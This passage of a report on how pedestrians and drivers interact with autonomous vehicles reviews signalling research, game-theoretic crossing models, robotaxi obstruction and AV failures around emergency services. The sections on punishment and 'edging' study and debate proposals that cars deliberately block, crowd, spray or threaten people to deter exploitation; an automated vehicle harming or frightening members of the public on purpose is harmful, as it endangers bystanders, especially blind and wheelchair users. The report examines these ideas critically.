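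These figures are low partly because a driver who carries on has little reason to wave. Drivers had priority at five of the six sites and slowed for the pedestrian in only about a quarter of encounters. But even if every gesture came from a driver who was giving way, only about 15% of those drivers would have gestured. Lee and colleagues avoided rush hour and chose roads with speed limits of around 50 km/h. They think people may signal more on slower roads, at close range and in standoffs.

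The observers had planned to record eye contact but stopped trying after pilot tests because they could not be sure when it happened. They questioned 144 pedestrians instead. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. Across the three cities, however, 27% said the driver had made eye contact with them.

Eye contact seems to matter most when a car's speed leaves room for doubt. De Winter and Dodou (2022), in *External human–machine interfaces*, describe an online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues in which people held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. The driver's gaze made no difference while the car was far away. People also would not cross in front of a car that was driving off, even if the driver looked at them. But when the car was slowing or waiting, eye contact made them more willing to cross. Uttley and colleagues found that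 pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters in a car park, where vehicles move slowly and few rules govern priority.

### Cars with a hidden driver

Researchers can study how people react to an empty driver's seat without building an AV. In the ghost-driver method, the driver hides inside a costume that looks like a car seat, and sensors and stickers on the outside suggest that the car drives itself. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues found in *Ghost driver* (2015) that the disguise convinced more than 80% of participants. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), they used it in a proof-of-concept study with 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle.

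Tran and colleagues conclude from early trials of apparently driverless cars that people read such a car's movements much as they read any other car's. *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes one such trial. According to de Winter and Dodou, the pedestrians in it usually crossed without noticing anything special about the car, and hardly changed how they walked even when the driver's seat looked empty.

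This supports relying on movement, with two reservations. People who didn't notice the empty seat may have assumed that someone was driving, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would treat a car they knew to be driverless. The method also only hides the driver, who still decides when to stop and go, so the car may avoid the hesitation that Brown describes in real AVs.

A much larger study at the University of Nottingham, *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), added displays to a ghost-driver car. It recorded more than ten hours of video covering 520 pedestrians and collected 64 survey responses. The three displays used human-like features to convey what the car was doing, what it was aware of and what it intended. The Engineer's *Pedestrian study gauges reactions to visual prompts on ghost driven 'autonomous' car* reports that they included expressive eyes, a face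 and short texts, and that pedestrians trusted some more than others. With only 64 responses for three designs, the survey is weak evidence for ranking them. Many of the pedestrians were also probably students and staff, because the study took place on a campus.

On busier streets, people may not notice a display. Cefkin and colleagues drove a car through a busy urban area, using a light strip on the car to show what it was about to do. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had not noticed it, though most liked the idea and expected to pay more attention once they were used to it. In another study in real traffic, Shutko and colleagues found that pedestrians looked at the supposed AV no more often when it had a signal than when it had none.

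### What a signal adds before the car slows

The clearest evidence that signals can help comes from a virtual-reality experiment, *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (2019). Participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross in front of an approaching car. The car either kept its speed or began braking 35 metres away and stopped 7.5 metres short of them. Some cars had no display, while others had one such as a brake light on the front, a smile, the word "WALK" or a moving strip of LEDs. If the car was going to stop, its display changed when it was 50, 35 or 20 metres away.

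De Winter and Dodou report that every display made people feel safer crossing when the car was stopping and less safe when it was not. The gain was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car began to brake.

If the car was travelling at 50 km/h, it would cover the 15 metres between the early signal and the start of braking in about 1.1 seconds, which is roughly the head start a light could give. Braking from 50 metres would give the same head start, though the car would reach its stopping point about 1.1 seconds later. Its passenger might lose no time if the pedestrian was still crossing. The experiment did not test earlier braking, so it is good evidence that an early signal is better than later braking alone, but not that a light is better than earlier braking.

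Pressing a button is also easier than stepping in front of a car. In addition, Lee and colleagues cite studies in which displays did not improve people's understanding of what an AV would do, apparently because people concentrated on its speed and movement.

### When the signal is wrong

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested what happens when pedestrians learn to trust a signal and it then fails. According to de Winter and Dodou, pedestrians in virtual reality met a series of cars with an LED strip that lit up to show that the car would stop. In the 19th encounter, the strip lit up but the car kept its speed. Many people stepped into the road, and the virtual car hit some of them.

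A real AV could cause the same mistake even if its light worked perfectly. Suppose it signals that it is stopping for someone further down the road, but has not detected a pedestrian closer to the car. She sees the light, assumes the signal is for her and steps out.

In Onkhar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people refused to cross in front of a car that was driving off, even when the driver looked at them. The results probably differ because that car's movement had already made clear what it was doing. A distant car that is going to drive past looks the same as one that has not yet started braking, so nothing contradicts the light until the car is close. A signal is therefore most useful when pedestrians cannot check it.

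Pedestrians can also misunderstand a working signal. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

### Why virtual reality shows clearer benefits

A review by Rouchitsas and Alm, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that signals usually have clear benefits in virtual reality but mixed results in trials with physical vehicles. One likely reason is that someone wearing a headset knows the approaching car matters and has little else to look at. She may also see the same signal enough times in an hour to learn it. On a street, she may be watching several cars or talking to a friend, and may see the signal only once.

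The measurements also differ, since virtual-reality studies often record reaction times and correct decisions, while street trials often rely on people's ratings afterwards. Ratings could miss a half-second benefit that reaction times would show, so the mixed results from street trials do not prove that signals fail outdoors.

Most experiments use one pedestrian and one car, largely because this makes it easier to attribute a difference to the signal. This setup is also simpler to build, since a second participant needs a linked simulator and the researchers have to decide whom the signal is addressing. According to *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025), the cars in crossing studies also mostly follow pre-recorded paths and do not react to the pedestrian. On a street, a car might respond to someone's hesitation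 by slowing further, which would make its intention clearer without a light.

This simple arrangement also leaves out the bystanders and other vehicles that make signals risky. Of the publications Tran and colleagues reviewed, only 14 examined malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust, and 13 examined familiarity or repeated exposure.

### What people who meet driverless cars want

In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 residents of US cities where driverless cars operate. A recruitment agency found 43 of them, seven came from a Reddit forum about self-driving cars, and two came through those seven. Of the 34 who said how often they encountered AVs on foot, 26 did so at least once a week. The sample was well educated, and 37 of the 45 people who reported their education had degrees.

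Nearly everyone (50) recognised AVs by their sensors. Thirty-one said they made eye contact with human drivers, and nine had tried to with an AV, sometimes when nobody was inside. Twenty-five found communication from AVs unclear or lacking, and 20 were unsure whether the cars had detected them. Yet 22 reported no encounters that felt unsafe.

The interviewers then asked about external signals.

| View | People who expressed it, out of 52 |
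|---|---|
| Wanted screens with symbols or text | 37 |
| Wanted the car to respond to people or give instructions, such as "Walk" | 36 |
| Wanted to know what the car intends to do | 32 |
| Wanted to know whether the car has detected them | 30 |
| Wanted to hear the car approaching | 27 |
| Wanted lights or light strips | 18 |
| Thought explicit information unnecessary | 16 |
| Thought signals useful only until people trust AVs | 8 |

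Researchers have studied lights more than any other kind of signal, but twice as many interviewees asked for screens as for lights. Many also wanted instructions, which reviews of the research advise against. These counts probably overstate how much people miss such signals in daily life, because the interviewers asked people directly when they would rely on one. Some interviewees were also thinking of Teslas with driver assistance, which still need a driver.

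People who saw no need for signals mostly pointed to how cautiously AVs drive. One person had ridden in AVs often enough to be sure they would stop, and so no longer tried to make eye contact with them. Demand for signals may therefore fall as people get used to the cars.

Nordhoff and colleagues found that people who had seen an AV keep its speed and nearly hit someone were more likely to consider signals useful. They compared dozens of themes with one another, so some of their correlations will have arisen by chance. A display would probably not have helped if the AV had failed to detect the person.

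### Eight arguments and their evidence

De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against external signals and five in favour.

| Argument | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| Against: movement already tells people enough | Well for ordinary crossings, less well at low speeds |
| Against: designs vary too much and lack a standard | Well, though regulators could choose a standard |
| Against: signals distract, confuse or create overreliance | Well for confusion and overreliance, little for distraction |
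| For: signals can reveal a plan before the car acts on it | Well in virtual reality, not yet on the street |
| For: people want signals | Well, but wanting them does not make them safer |
| For: signals can show more than the next manoeuvre | Some support from small experiments |
| For: eye contact matters and AVs lack it | Well when a car is slow or waiting |
| For: people misread movement | Well, but signals are only one remedy |

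One of the most consistent findings is that people like signals. In the button experiment, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without a display last. Staff at an airport worked around 102 vehicles fitted with a front brake light for three and a half months, and the 197 who answered a survey reported good experiences with the light more often than bad ones. But people can value a signal without finding it very informative. Of 30 people who met an automated shuttle with a display in mixed traffic, 17 called external communication necessary, and 14 said it made no difference to how well they could understand or predict the shuttle.

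Signals can also acknowledge a pedestrian's actions. In another virtual-reality study, pedestrians stopped gesturing sooner when the car responded to a hand gesture with the words "I SEE YOU". Such a signal would have helped the family who waved a driverless car on, but only if the car had interpreted the wave correctly.

The argument about misread movement is based on crashes with human drivers. Habibovic and Davidsson examined 56 crashes at European intersections that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In 36, the pedestrian or cyclist had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming the driver had seen them. An early signal might have prevented some of these crashes. De Winter and Dodou note that an AV could also prevent such crashes by detecting people reliably and slowing down.

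Making the movement more expressive may not solve the problem. Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animated clips of a car that moved sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. When it moved towards them, they were slightly more likely to expect it to stop, but few understood why it had moved. Many thought that the car was avoiding them, or that the driver or the hardware had made an error.

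Teaching people what a signal means may reduce confusion without removing overreliance. Nordhoff and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer people crossed in front of AVs with a signal after formal instruction. They were still more likely to cross when the signal was present than when it was not.

### Blind pedestrians, children and cyclists

Blind pedestrians cannot see a car braking or a light on its bumper, so most of this research does not apply to them. Electric cars are also quiet, and become quieter as they slow to let someone cross. A sound could tell a blind pedestrian that a car is there, but she also needs to know whether it is waiting for her. Waymo's cars can play a melody, but its purpose is to help passengers with low vision find their ride.

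Eleven of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees wanted signals that people with impaired sight or hearing could use, and eleven opposed sounds because of the noise or the mental effort of following them. Traffic engineers faced a similar dispute over audible signals at pedestrian crossings in the mid-twentieth century. Tran and colleagues recount that major American organisations representing blind people disagreed about whether such signals were necessary, partly because poor ones could increase the danger. The debate later moved to which crossings needed them and what form they should take. Tran and colleagues want researchers to ask similar questions about AV signals, but they found only eleven publications that focused on people with different physical, sensory or cognitive abilities.

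The observations of ordinary traffic include almost no children. Of the 695 pedestrians whose age Lee and colleagues' observers estimated, only 12 appeared to be under 13, so the finding that people manage without signals is about adults. A clear message might help a child who judges speed poorly, but the child might not be able to read it and might be less likely than an adult to check the next lane before obeying it. Tran and colleagues found 30 publications that focused on age, including some on older people.

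Cyclists often ride with an AV behind them, so a display on the front of the car is little use unless they turn round. They can hear a sound without turning, but one cyclist told Nordhoff and colleagues that streets were too loud for sounds to work. Another said she felt powerless when an AV never stopped for her, because she could neither make eye contact nor get a reaction by shouting or ringing her bell. She needed the car to detect her and give way. A third was frustrated that an AV kept creeping towards him, which the company could fix by changing how the car moves.

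### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would use real driverless cars on ordinary streets. Some cars would brake as they do now and others would brake earlier, and each group would include cars with and without a light showing that the car was going to stop. If the light helped pedestrians only when cars braked late, operators could get the same benefit by making the cars brake earlier. If it also helped when cars braked early, it would be giving pedestrians information that they could not get from the car's movement.

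Researchers would need to assign these versions to whole districts at random. If lit and unlit AVs shared the same streets, pedestrians might assume an unlit car would not stop, which would make the light look more useful than it is. The trial should also run for months, so that people have time to learn the signal and perhaps to trust it too much.

Researchers would mainly measure how soon people set off, how often they turned back and how often they came close to being hit. If waiting times typically vary by about 2 seconds, detecting an average difference of 0.2 seconds between two versions would take roughly 1,600 encounters with each. The real number would be higher, because people in the same district tend to behave alike. But to be 95% confident that a signal leads someone into a car's path less than once in 100,000 encounters, researchers would need about 300,000 encounters in which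 it never happened. Only a company with a large fleet could collect that many, and it would need regulators' permission for a light that showed more than the driving mode.

Averages from such a trial would still hide how the groups with the most at stake responded. Districts with schools could provide enough encounters with children, and the cars could record how cyclists responded when an AV came up behind them. Too few blind pedestrians would pass by chance, so researchers would have to recruit volunteers and test sounds with them at low speed. Sending false signals on a public street would be unethical, so researchers would have to search the recordings for cases in which a car signalled to one person and somebody else stepped out.

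## Do people take advantage of a car that always yields?

Once pedestrians learn that an AV will always stop for them, they have little reason to wait for it. In an online experiment that paid people to finish quickly, most pushed in front of a car that always gave way. But on real streets, people have mostly obstructed robotaxis for other reasons, such as protest or harassment, and robotaxis do not always yield.

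### Crossing with impunity

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) summarises the argument of his paper *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. Pedestrians usually give way to cars even when they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver might be drunk or distracted. An AV is not drunk or distracted and it follows the law, so a pedestrian who knows this can step out and expect it to stop.

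To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose a pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting and considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then worthwhile if the chance of the car failing to stop is below 1 in 100,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times, her average loss from stepping out is 100 seconds, so she waits. With AVs that fail once in a million times, her average loss falls to 1 second, so she steps out.

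Pedestrians can take advantage of AVs only if they can recognise them or if few human drivers are left, as Millard-Ball concedes in *Self-driving cars will pave way for people-friendly streets, says study* (Huseyin, 2016). With the figures above, a pedestrian who could not tell AVs from human-driven cars would step out only if human drivers made up less than about 9% of traffic. She must also trust the AV to detect her and expect not to be fined.

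The car also needs room to stop. Assuming the same response time and braking as in the earlier safe-distance calculation, an AV needs about 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 7 metres from 20 km/h. People could therefore exploit its yielding mainly on slow streets, such as those in the dense city centres that Millard-Ball considers.

Millard-Ball thinks cities might gain from this. People could cross where they liked, cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and children could play in residential streets. Driving would be slow enough that some people would walk or cycle instead. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him comparing the AV passenger's experience to driving along a street full of unsupervised five-year-olds. Automated buses would face the same delays, so bus passengers would be held up too. The stops could also endanger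 drivers behind. Huseyin reports Millard-Ball's observation that in almost all collisions involving Google's self-driving cars, another driver hit them from behind, surprised that they had stopped for a pedestrian.

Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Millard-Ball's alternative scenarios. In one, cities protect traffic by putting up fences, fining people who cross illegally and holding pedestrians mainly liable for crashes. In another, people keep driving instead of switching to autonomous cars, because pedestrians still wait for human drivers.

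### Sequential Chicken, worked backwards

*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) introduced Sequential Chicken, a model that extends the game of chicken over the whole approach. It divides each party's path into squares, numbered down to zero where the paths cross. On every turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). They cannot stop, swerve or signal. If both are in square 0 or 1 at the same time, they crash. The model measures how bad a crash is by the number of seconds someone would give up to avoid it.

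Let *v*(*y*, *x*) be what the two can expect when the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian is *x* squares away. It is the equilibrium value of a game with four possible results:

*v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1), *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2), *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) and *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2).

Since both always move forward, every game ends. A computer can therefore start with the final positions and work backwards.

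Suppose a crash costs 3 seconds and each turn lasts one second, so that one slow move costs half a second. If both are two squares away, every combination of moves takes them into squares 0 and 1, and they crash. If both are three squares away, they face these losses:

| | Car moves fast | Car moves slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian moves fast** | Each loses 3 | Pedestrian loses 0, car loses 0.5 |
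| **Pedestrian moves slowly** | Pedestrian loses 0.5, car loses 0 | Each loses 3.5 |

When both move slowly, they only postpone the crash by a turn. As on the narrow road, there are two stable outcomes and no reason to expect one over the other, so the model uses the equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the car moves fast with probability *p*, the pedestrian loses an average of 3*p* seconds by moving fast and 0.5*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) seconds by moving slowly. The two losses are equal when *p* is 58%. Each therefore slows 42% of the time and expects to lose 1.75 seconds.

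The previous step, when both are four squares away, depends on that result. If both move fast, they reach the position where a crash is certain and lose 3 seconds. If both move slowly, they lose half a second and then face the game above, for a total loss of 2.25 seconds. If only one slows, that one has to slow again on the next turn to stay clear and loses 1 second, while the other loses nothing. The same calculation gives each a 47% chance of slowing. The chance is 37% at five squares and 26% at seven, so both become more likely to slow as they get closer, except for a small drop at the last step.

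If the car always slowed, the pedestrian's best response would be to move fast every time, and a car that met enough pedestrians would stop making progress, which is known as the freezing robot problem. Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only way to signal intent, each side's best strategy must include some chance of letting a collision happen.

### Twenty-seven people and a very slow vehicle

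*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the model with a small one-passenger vehicle. Each of 27 people crossed in front of it 20 times. Twice a second, the vehicle's computer estimated when the vehicle and the pedestrian would each reach the point where their paths crossed. If the two times were close enough for a collision, the computer chose full or half speed at random, using the model's probabilities.

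The recordings contained 572 of these conflict states. The pedestrian slowed immediately in 26% of them and eventually went first in 57%. After each crossing that the pedestrian won, the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point, and after each loss, further away. This kept the contests close and would have pushed the 57% figure towards half, so it is not an estimate of how often people would go first on a street.

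As pedestrians went from 4 metres to 1 metre before the crossing point, they became more likely to slow, roughly as the model predicts. Within 1 metre, nearly all of them slowed, whereas the model predicts about half. The model best fitted their behaviour when it treated a crash as equivalent to a delay of only 3 seconds.

Nobody would let a car hit them to save 3 seconds, but this vehicle could hardly have hurt anyone because its top speed was 0.2 metres per second. At 30 km/h, it would have about 1,700 times as much kinetic energy. To match its speed, participants had to put one foot in every floor tile. This slowed them to between a third and a quarter of their usual pace and gave them much longer to decide than they would have at a kerb. A safety operator on board could also stop the vehicle by releasing a switch.

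The operator made three emergency stops. The participants involved later said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. Their explanation supports Millard-Ball's argument more directly than the fitted model does, because they pushed in knowing that someone would stop the vehicle.

The 3 seconds may partly measure discomfort at getting close to the vehicle. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) reports a similar crash cost from a laboratory study in which pairs of people walked towards each other. In virtual reality, where a car could appear to hit participants, the fitted cost was almost infinite. The real-vehicle experiment therefore supports the model's account of when people slow down, but is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept in traffic.

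The study also had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it cannot show that a vehicle makes better progress by sometimes not yielding. The software also treated a crash as equivalent to losing 100 seconds, a much larger loss than the pedestrians seemed to be weighing.

### Punishing drivers who push in

Drivers can take advantage of a cautious car too. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. A person and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever car started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds, earning 13 cents a round minus a cent for every two seconds they took.

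For the 18 people in the control group, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision. A participant "bullied" the car by forcing it off the bridge when it had the right of way, or by blocking it until time ran out. The 37 people in the experimental group met a car that behaved the same way until they bullied it, then punished them in the next round. If they behaved fairly in that round, the car went back to cooperating.

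The researchers wanted a punishment that would deter people without costing the car more than necessary. In the notation used earlier, the car chooses

the plan *u* that maximises *R*_car(*u*, *u*\*_driver(*u*)), provided that *R*_driver(*u*, *u*\*_driver(*u*)) ≤ *θ*.

Here *θ* caps what the driver can earn, even if she responds as well as she can. Without this cap, the car follows an ordinary Stackelberg strategy, which on the bridge means always going first. The harshest punishment would be to block the driver forever. Cooper and colleagues set *θ* at 2 cents, which made the car block her for 18 seconds before crossing.

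In the simplified game used to calculate the strategy, going first was worth about 12 cents to the driver and going second about 10. Bullying therefore gained her about 2 cents, but the punishment cost her at least 8 in the next round.

| | Control group | Experimental group |
|---|---|---|
| Never bullied | 2 | 6 |
| Bullied once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

Everyone in the control group who bullied the car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 people who bullied it in the experimental group. A difference this large would arise by chance less than twice in a thousand experiments. Most of the control group knew they were being unfair. Only 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% said the car's was.

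The car also honked while someone was bullying it and throughout each punishment round. Without the horn, participants had not understood why the car was behaving as it did. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the honking from that of the punishment, although most comments in the exit survey mentioned the lost time.

The control group shows that people will exploit a cautious car when they are paid to hurry and can't get hurt. The punishment, blocking a bridge for 18 seconds, would be harder to use on a real road. It works in the experiment because the driver meets the same car again in the next round. A driver who pushes past a robotaxi may not meet another for weeks. A company could share number plates across its fleet, but it would then be punishing people based on a record that might be wrong. The blockage would also delay everyone behind the offender.

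### What people do around robotaxis

Surveys suggest that some pedestrians would take more risks with AVs. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian questionnaire by Zhao and colleagues, in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of AVs than in front of human drivers. They also thought that crossing in front of AVs was less dangerous. In a Chinese survey of 589 people by Feng and colleagues, those who trusted AVs more were more willing to cross.

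Intentions are weak evidence of what people do at a kerb, and some of the behavioural studies described earlier suggest that people don't take advantage of a yielding car. Pedestrians who met a car with a hidden driver hardly changed how they walked. In Karabag and colleagues' simulator, drivers tended to stop for the AV even when going would have earned them more points. But the Chinese standards institute has complained that drivers cut in front of cars with turquoise lamps, which may mean that people exploit software they expect to be cautious.

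Robotaxis do not always yield. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* gives Waymo's reply that its cars look for signs that a person intends to cross, such as forward movement, and might not stop if cars alongside don't. Fowler had put one foot on the crosswalk and then waited. Anyone who assumes that such a car will stop takes a larger risk than Millard-Ball's argument allows for. By late 2025, The Wall Street Journal was describing Waymo's cars as impatient with pedestrians.

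Much of the obstruction that journalists have reported was not meant to save time. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel urged people to put traffic cones on the hoods of empty robotaxis. Fortune (2023) reports that the group said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and that California regulators were about to decide whether Waymo and its rival Cruise could expand. An organiser told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the cars were vulnerable even without the cones.

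Other people target the passengers. In a 2024 case reported by KQED, two men stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. Slashdot's *Some Passengers Riding in Waymo's Driverless Cars Face Uncomfortable Situations* quotes a Washington Post article about four passengers, three of them women, who described harassment or threats. A man tried to get into one passenger's car at a red light and briefly showed what looked like a knife.

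Some people take advantage of these cars only for fun. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) uses "griefing", a word from online games, for behaviour that its researchers filmed around a car with a hidden driver. The behaviour ranged from playful to aggressive. Gizmodo describes young people jumping from Waymo cars in San Francisco in 2025.

People who block a car to trap its passenger, like pedestrians who step out to save time, rely on the car not running them over. But a small delay or a honk would not deter a man who wants to frighten the passenger, and a protester may welcome the attention. If there is room, the passenger needs the car to reverse or drive round the person. Otherwise, the passenger needs help from the company or the police.

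These reports show that obstruction happens, but not how often. They also do not compare how readily people step out in front of AVs and human drivers at the same crossing. A company could make that comparison from its own recordings, since its cars film the surrounding traffic as well as the people in front of them.

### Whether a car may pose a threat

In Sequential Chicken, a player's expected loss includes the chance of a crash multiplied by the loss from a crash. If the expected loss for a whole encounter is about one second and a crash counts as a loss of a million seconds, the chance of a crash can be at most one in a million. Over ten million encounters, a fleet programmed this way could hit as many as ten people.

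Camara and Fox call provoking an occasional crash unethical, and warn that the law might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated killing. Human drivers are not a precedent for deliberate crashes. According to Millard-Ball, people wait for human drivers mainly because the drivers might be distracted or drunk, not because they intend to hit somebody now and then.

Camara and Fox propose replacing the rare crash with a milder penalty that the car imposes more often. In the example above, the crash risk is as bad for the pedestrian as losing up to one second per encounter. A penalty as bad as losing 3 seconds would have the same effect if the car imposed it in one encounter in three. They suggest that the car could come uncomfortably close. They cite research on personal space in which the zone people reserve for close acquaintances is roughly 0.45 to 1.2 metres.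 They also discuss sounding a horn, spraying water and showing the offender on a video billboard.

Frightening someone is much less serious than injuring them, but it still harms a member of the public on purpose. Camara and Fox compare it to Facebook's widely criticized experiment, which showed some users sadder news without their consent. A car that moves close to people also has less room for error.

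The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on whether an AV should ever "edge through" pedestrians, which would put anyone who did not move at some risk of injury. Of the 125 people and organisations that responded, about 60 strongly opposed it and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions. Fox told the commissions that a vehicle must pose a credible threat to make any progress. The AV company Wayve thought edging would probably be necessary in most urban centres, given how people already behave.

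Disability groups raised an objection that game theory leaves out. A threat can change someone's behaviour only if she notices it and can move. A blind pedestrian may not know that the car is edging towards her, and a wheelchair user may not be able to get out of its way quickly. The car would put them at the greatest risk even though they had done nothing to exploit it.

The consultation grouped edging forward to encourage people to give way with deliberately allowing contact, but one respondent, Apollo Vehicle Safety, wanted to keep the two separate. An AV can creep forward at walking pace without endangering people, as long as it always keeps enough room to stop. A slow approach or a spoken warning may be enough to get most people to move. Someone determined to stand in front of the car could still delay it, but that is better than programming the car to risk hitting someone.

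### Fines and disguises

Fines could deter people without any physical threat. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist at a zebra crossing who can recognise AVs. The AV always stopped, so the cyclist always rode across. When they added a 15-point fine that the cyclist was certain to receive, the cyclist gave way and the AV went first.

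But Michieli and Badia changed other payoffs at the same time. Riding across in front of a stopped AV was originally worth 20 points to the cyclist, and waiting while the AV also waited was worth 3. The fine alone would have reduced riding to 5 points, still more than waiting, so their result also depended on raising the value of waiting to 15. With the original values, the fine would have to exceed 17 points to make waiting the better choice, or 170 if police caught only one offender in ten.

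AVs' cameras could make offenders easier to catch, and several respondents to the British consultation suggested making it an offence to obstruct an AV. The walking and cycling charity Sustrans opposed laws that would stop people crossing where they wish. Others pointed out that many rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the road. In the United States, Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that automated fines are politically impossible, and notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020.

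Companies could instead make AVs harder to identify. In the example at the start of this section, a pedestrian who could not tell the cars apart would keep waiting until AVs made up about 91% of traffic. A disguise would have to hide the empty driver's seat and the sensors, which nearly all of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees used to recognise AVs. Disguising AVs would also prevent people from learning how they differ from human drivers, and people would wave at cars that cannot respond.

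Regulators are proposing lamps that identify AVs. If drivers and pedestrians exploit cautious cars, the lamps will make this easier. Operators could test this by switching the lamps on and off at random during a trial and comparing how often people cut in or step out in front of the car.

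## Why driverless cars have failed around police, firefighters and school buses

A police officer at a junction can overrule the traffic lights by raising a hand. To obey her, an AV has to detect her, interpret the gesture and give it priority over the lights. If any of these steps fails, she needs another way to direct the car, because there is no driver to speak to. In several of the best-documented failures, the car detected a school bus or an officer but responded incorrectly. In others, the car stopped because its software was uncertain, and nobody at the scene could easily move it.

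### Eleven incidents and their labels

Tandon and colleagues compiled 11 incidents from 2022 to 2026 and labelled each by the part of the system that seemed to fail. They labelled five as failures of perception, six as failures of planning and seven as failures of control, which carries out the steering and braking. Seven of the 11 incidents have two labels.

Five of the 11 cases come from a single hearing of the California State Assembly's transportation committee in April 2024. Another four come from local news reports, and two from documents that San Francisco agencies wrote while objecting to robotaxis. One case involved a food-delivery robot, rather than a car, that got in the way of a fire truck.

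The labels are inferences from descriptions of what the vehicles did. A car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to detect the siren, wrongly predicted the ambulance's path or stayed still because its software rated that as safest, and a witness cannot tell which. The "control" label also covers different problems, including a car driving without headlights, a car that left a police stop and a group of cars that stalled together. In the last two cases, the steering and brakes may have worked, and the main problem was that people had no way to tell the cars what to do.

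Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of incidents is small, because companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently and no central record exists. They hope the sample is representative, but nobody can check this without such a record. The sample is useful for identifying kinds of failure but not for working out which kind is most common.

### San Francisco's complaints

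In April 2022, San Francisco police pulled over an AV that was driving at night without headlights. After an officer walked away from it, the car moved forward a little, then stopped again and turned on its hazard lights. A human driver who did this would appear to be fleeing. If the car was only moving to a better place to stop, a display reading "Pulling over ahead" would have made that clear to the officer. This is one of the few cases here where an external signal is the obvious remedy.

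By 2023 the city's complaints were more serious. Its transportation agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in traffic lanes, holding up buses, light rail and streetcars. The robotaxis had also blocked fire stations, entered emergency scenes and behaved unpredictably near crews, who had to follow a complicated procedure before they could drive the cars away. In the North Beach neighbourhood, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and got stuck close together in narrow streets. At the 2024 hearing, the committee heard that AVs had driven through emergency scenes and into downed wires, and that one had driven away from police officers during a stop.

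The North Beach account comes from the city's request that California reconsider its decision to let Waymo's rival Cruise expand its service, so the city had a reason to pick striking examples. But even one such event shows that a fallback designed for a single car can fail when many cars use it at once.

Two of the six approaches could have reduced these blockages, though neither would help a car that can no longer move. One is the ranking of stopping places suggested earlier, which would put a side street ahead of a streetcar track. The other is giving weight to other people's interests, which would have a similar effect because delaying a streetcar with 60 passengers for five minutes adds up to five hours of lost time.

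### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. It then moved off with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. In a recall filing the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and had tried to pull over instead of staying where it was. Cruise had already suspended its driverless service nationwide in October. Tandon and colleagues summarise hearing evidence that the company did not fully disclose the dragging at first.

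The dragging happened because the car did not stay stopped, though Tandon and colleagues present the crash as a case in which a sudden stop did harm. Pulling over is a normal way to reach the minimal risk condition and makes sense after a scrape with another car, but here the car had misidentified what it hit.

Because the software did not register that she was there, giving more weight to her safety would not have changed its decision, and neither signals nor readable movement would have helped. Training in simulation would have helped only if someone had thought to include a person under the car. A more reliable safeguard would have been a fixed rule that, after hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays still until somebody has checked underneath. Such a rule would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a minor bump, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone.

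### Dark traffic lights and a shooting scene

In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped where they were, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. It said a spike in these requests had delayed the replies.

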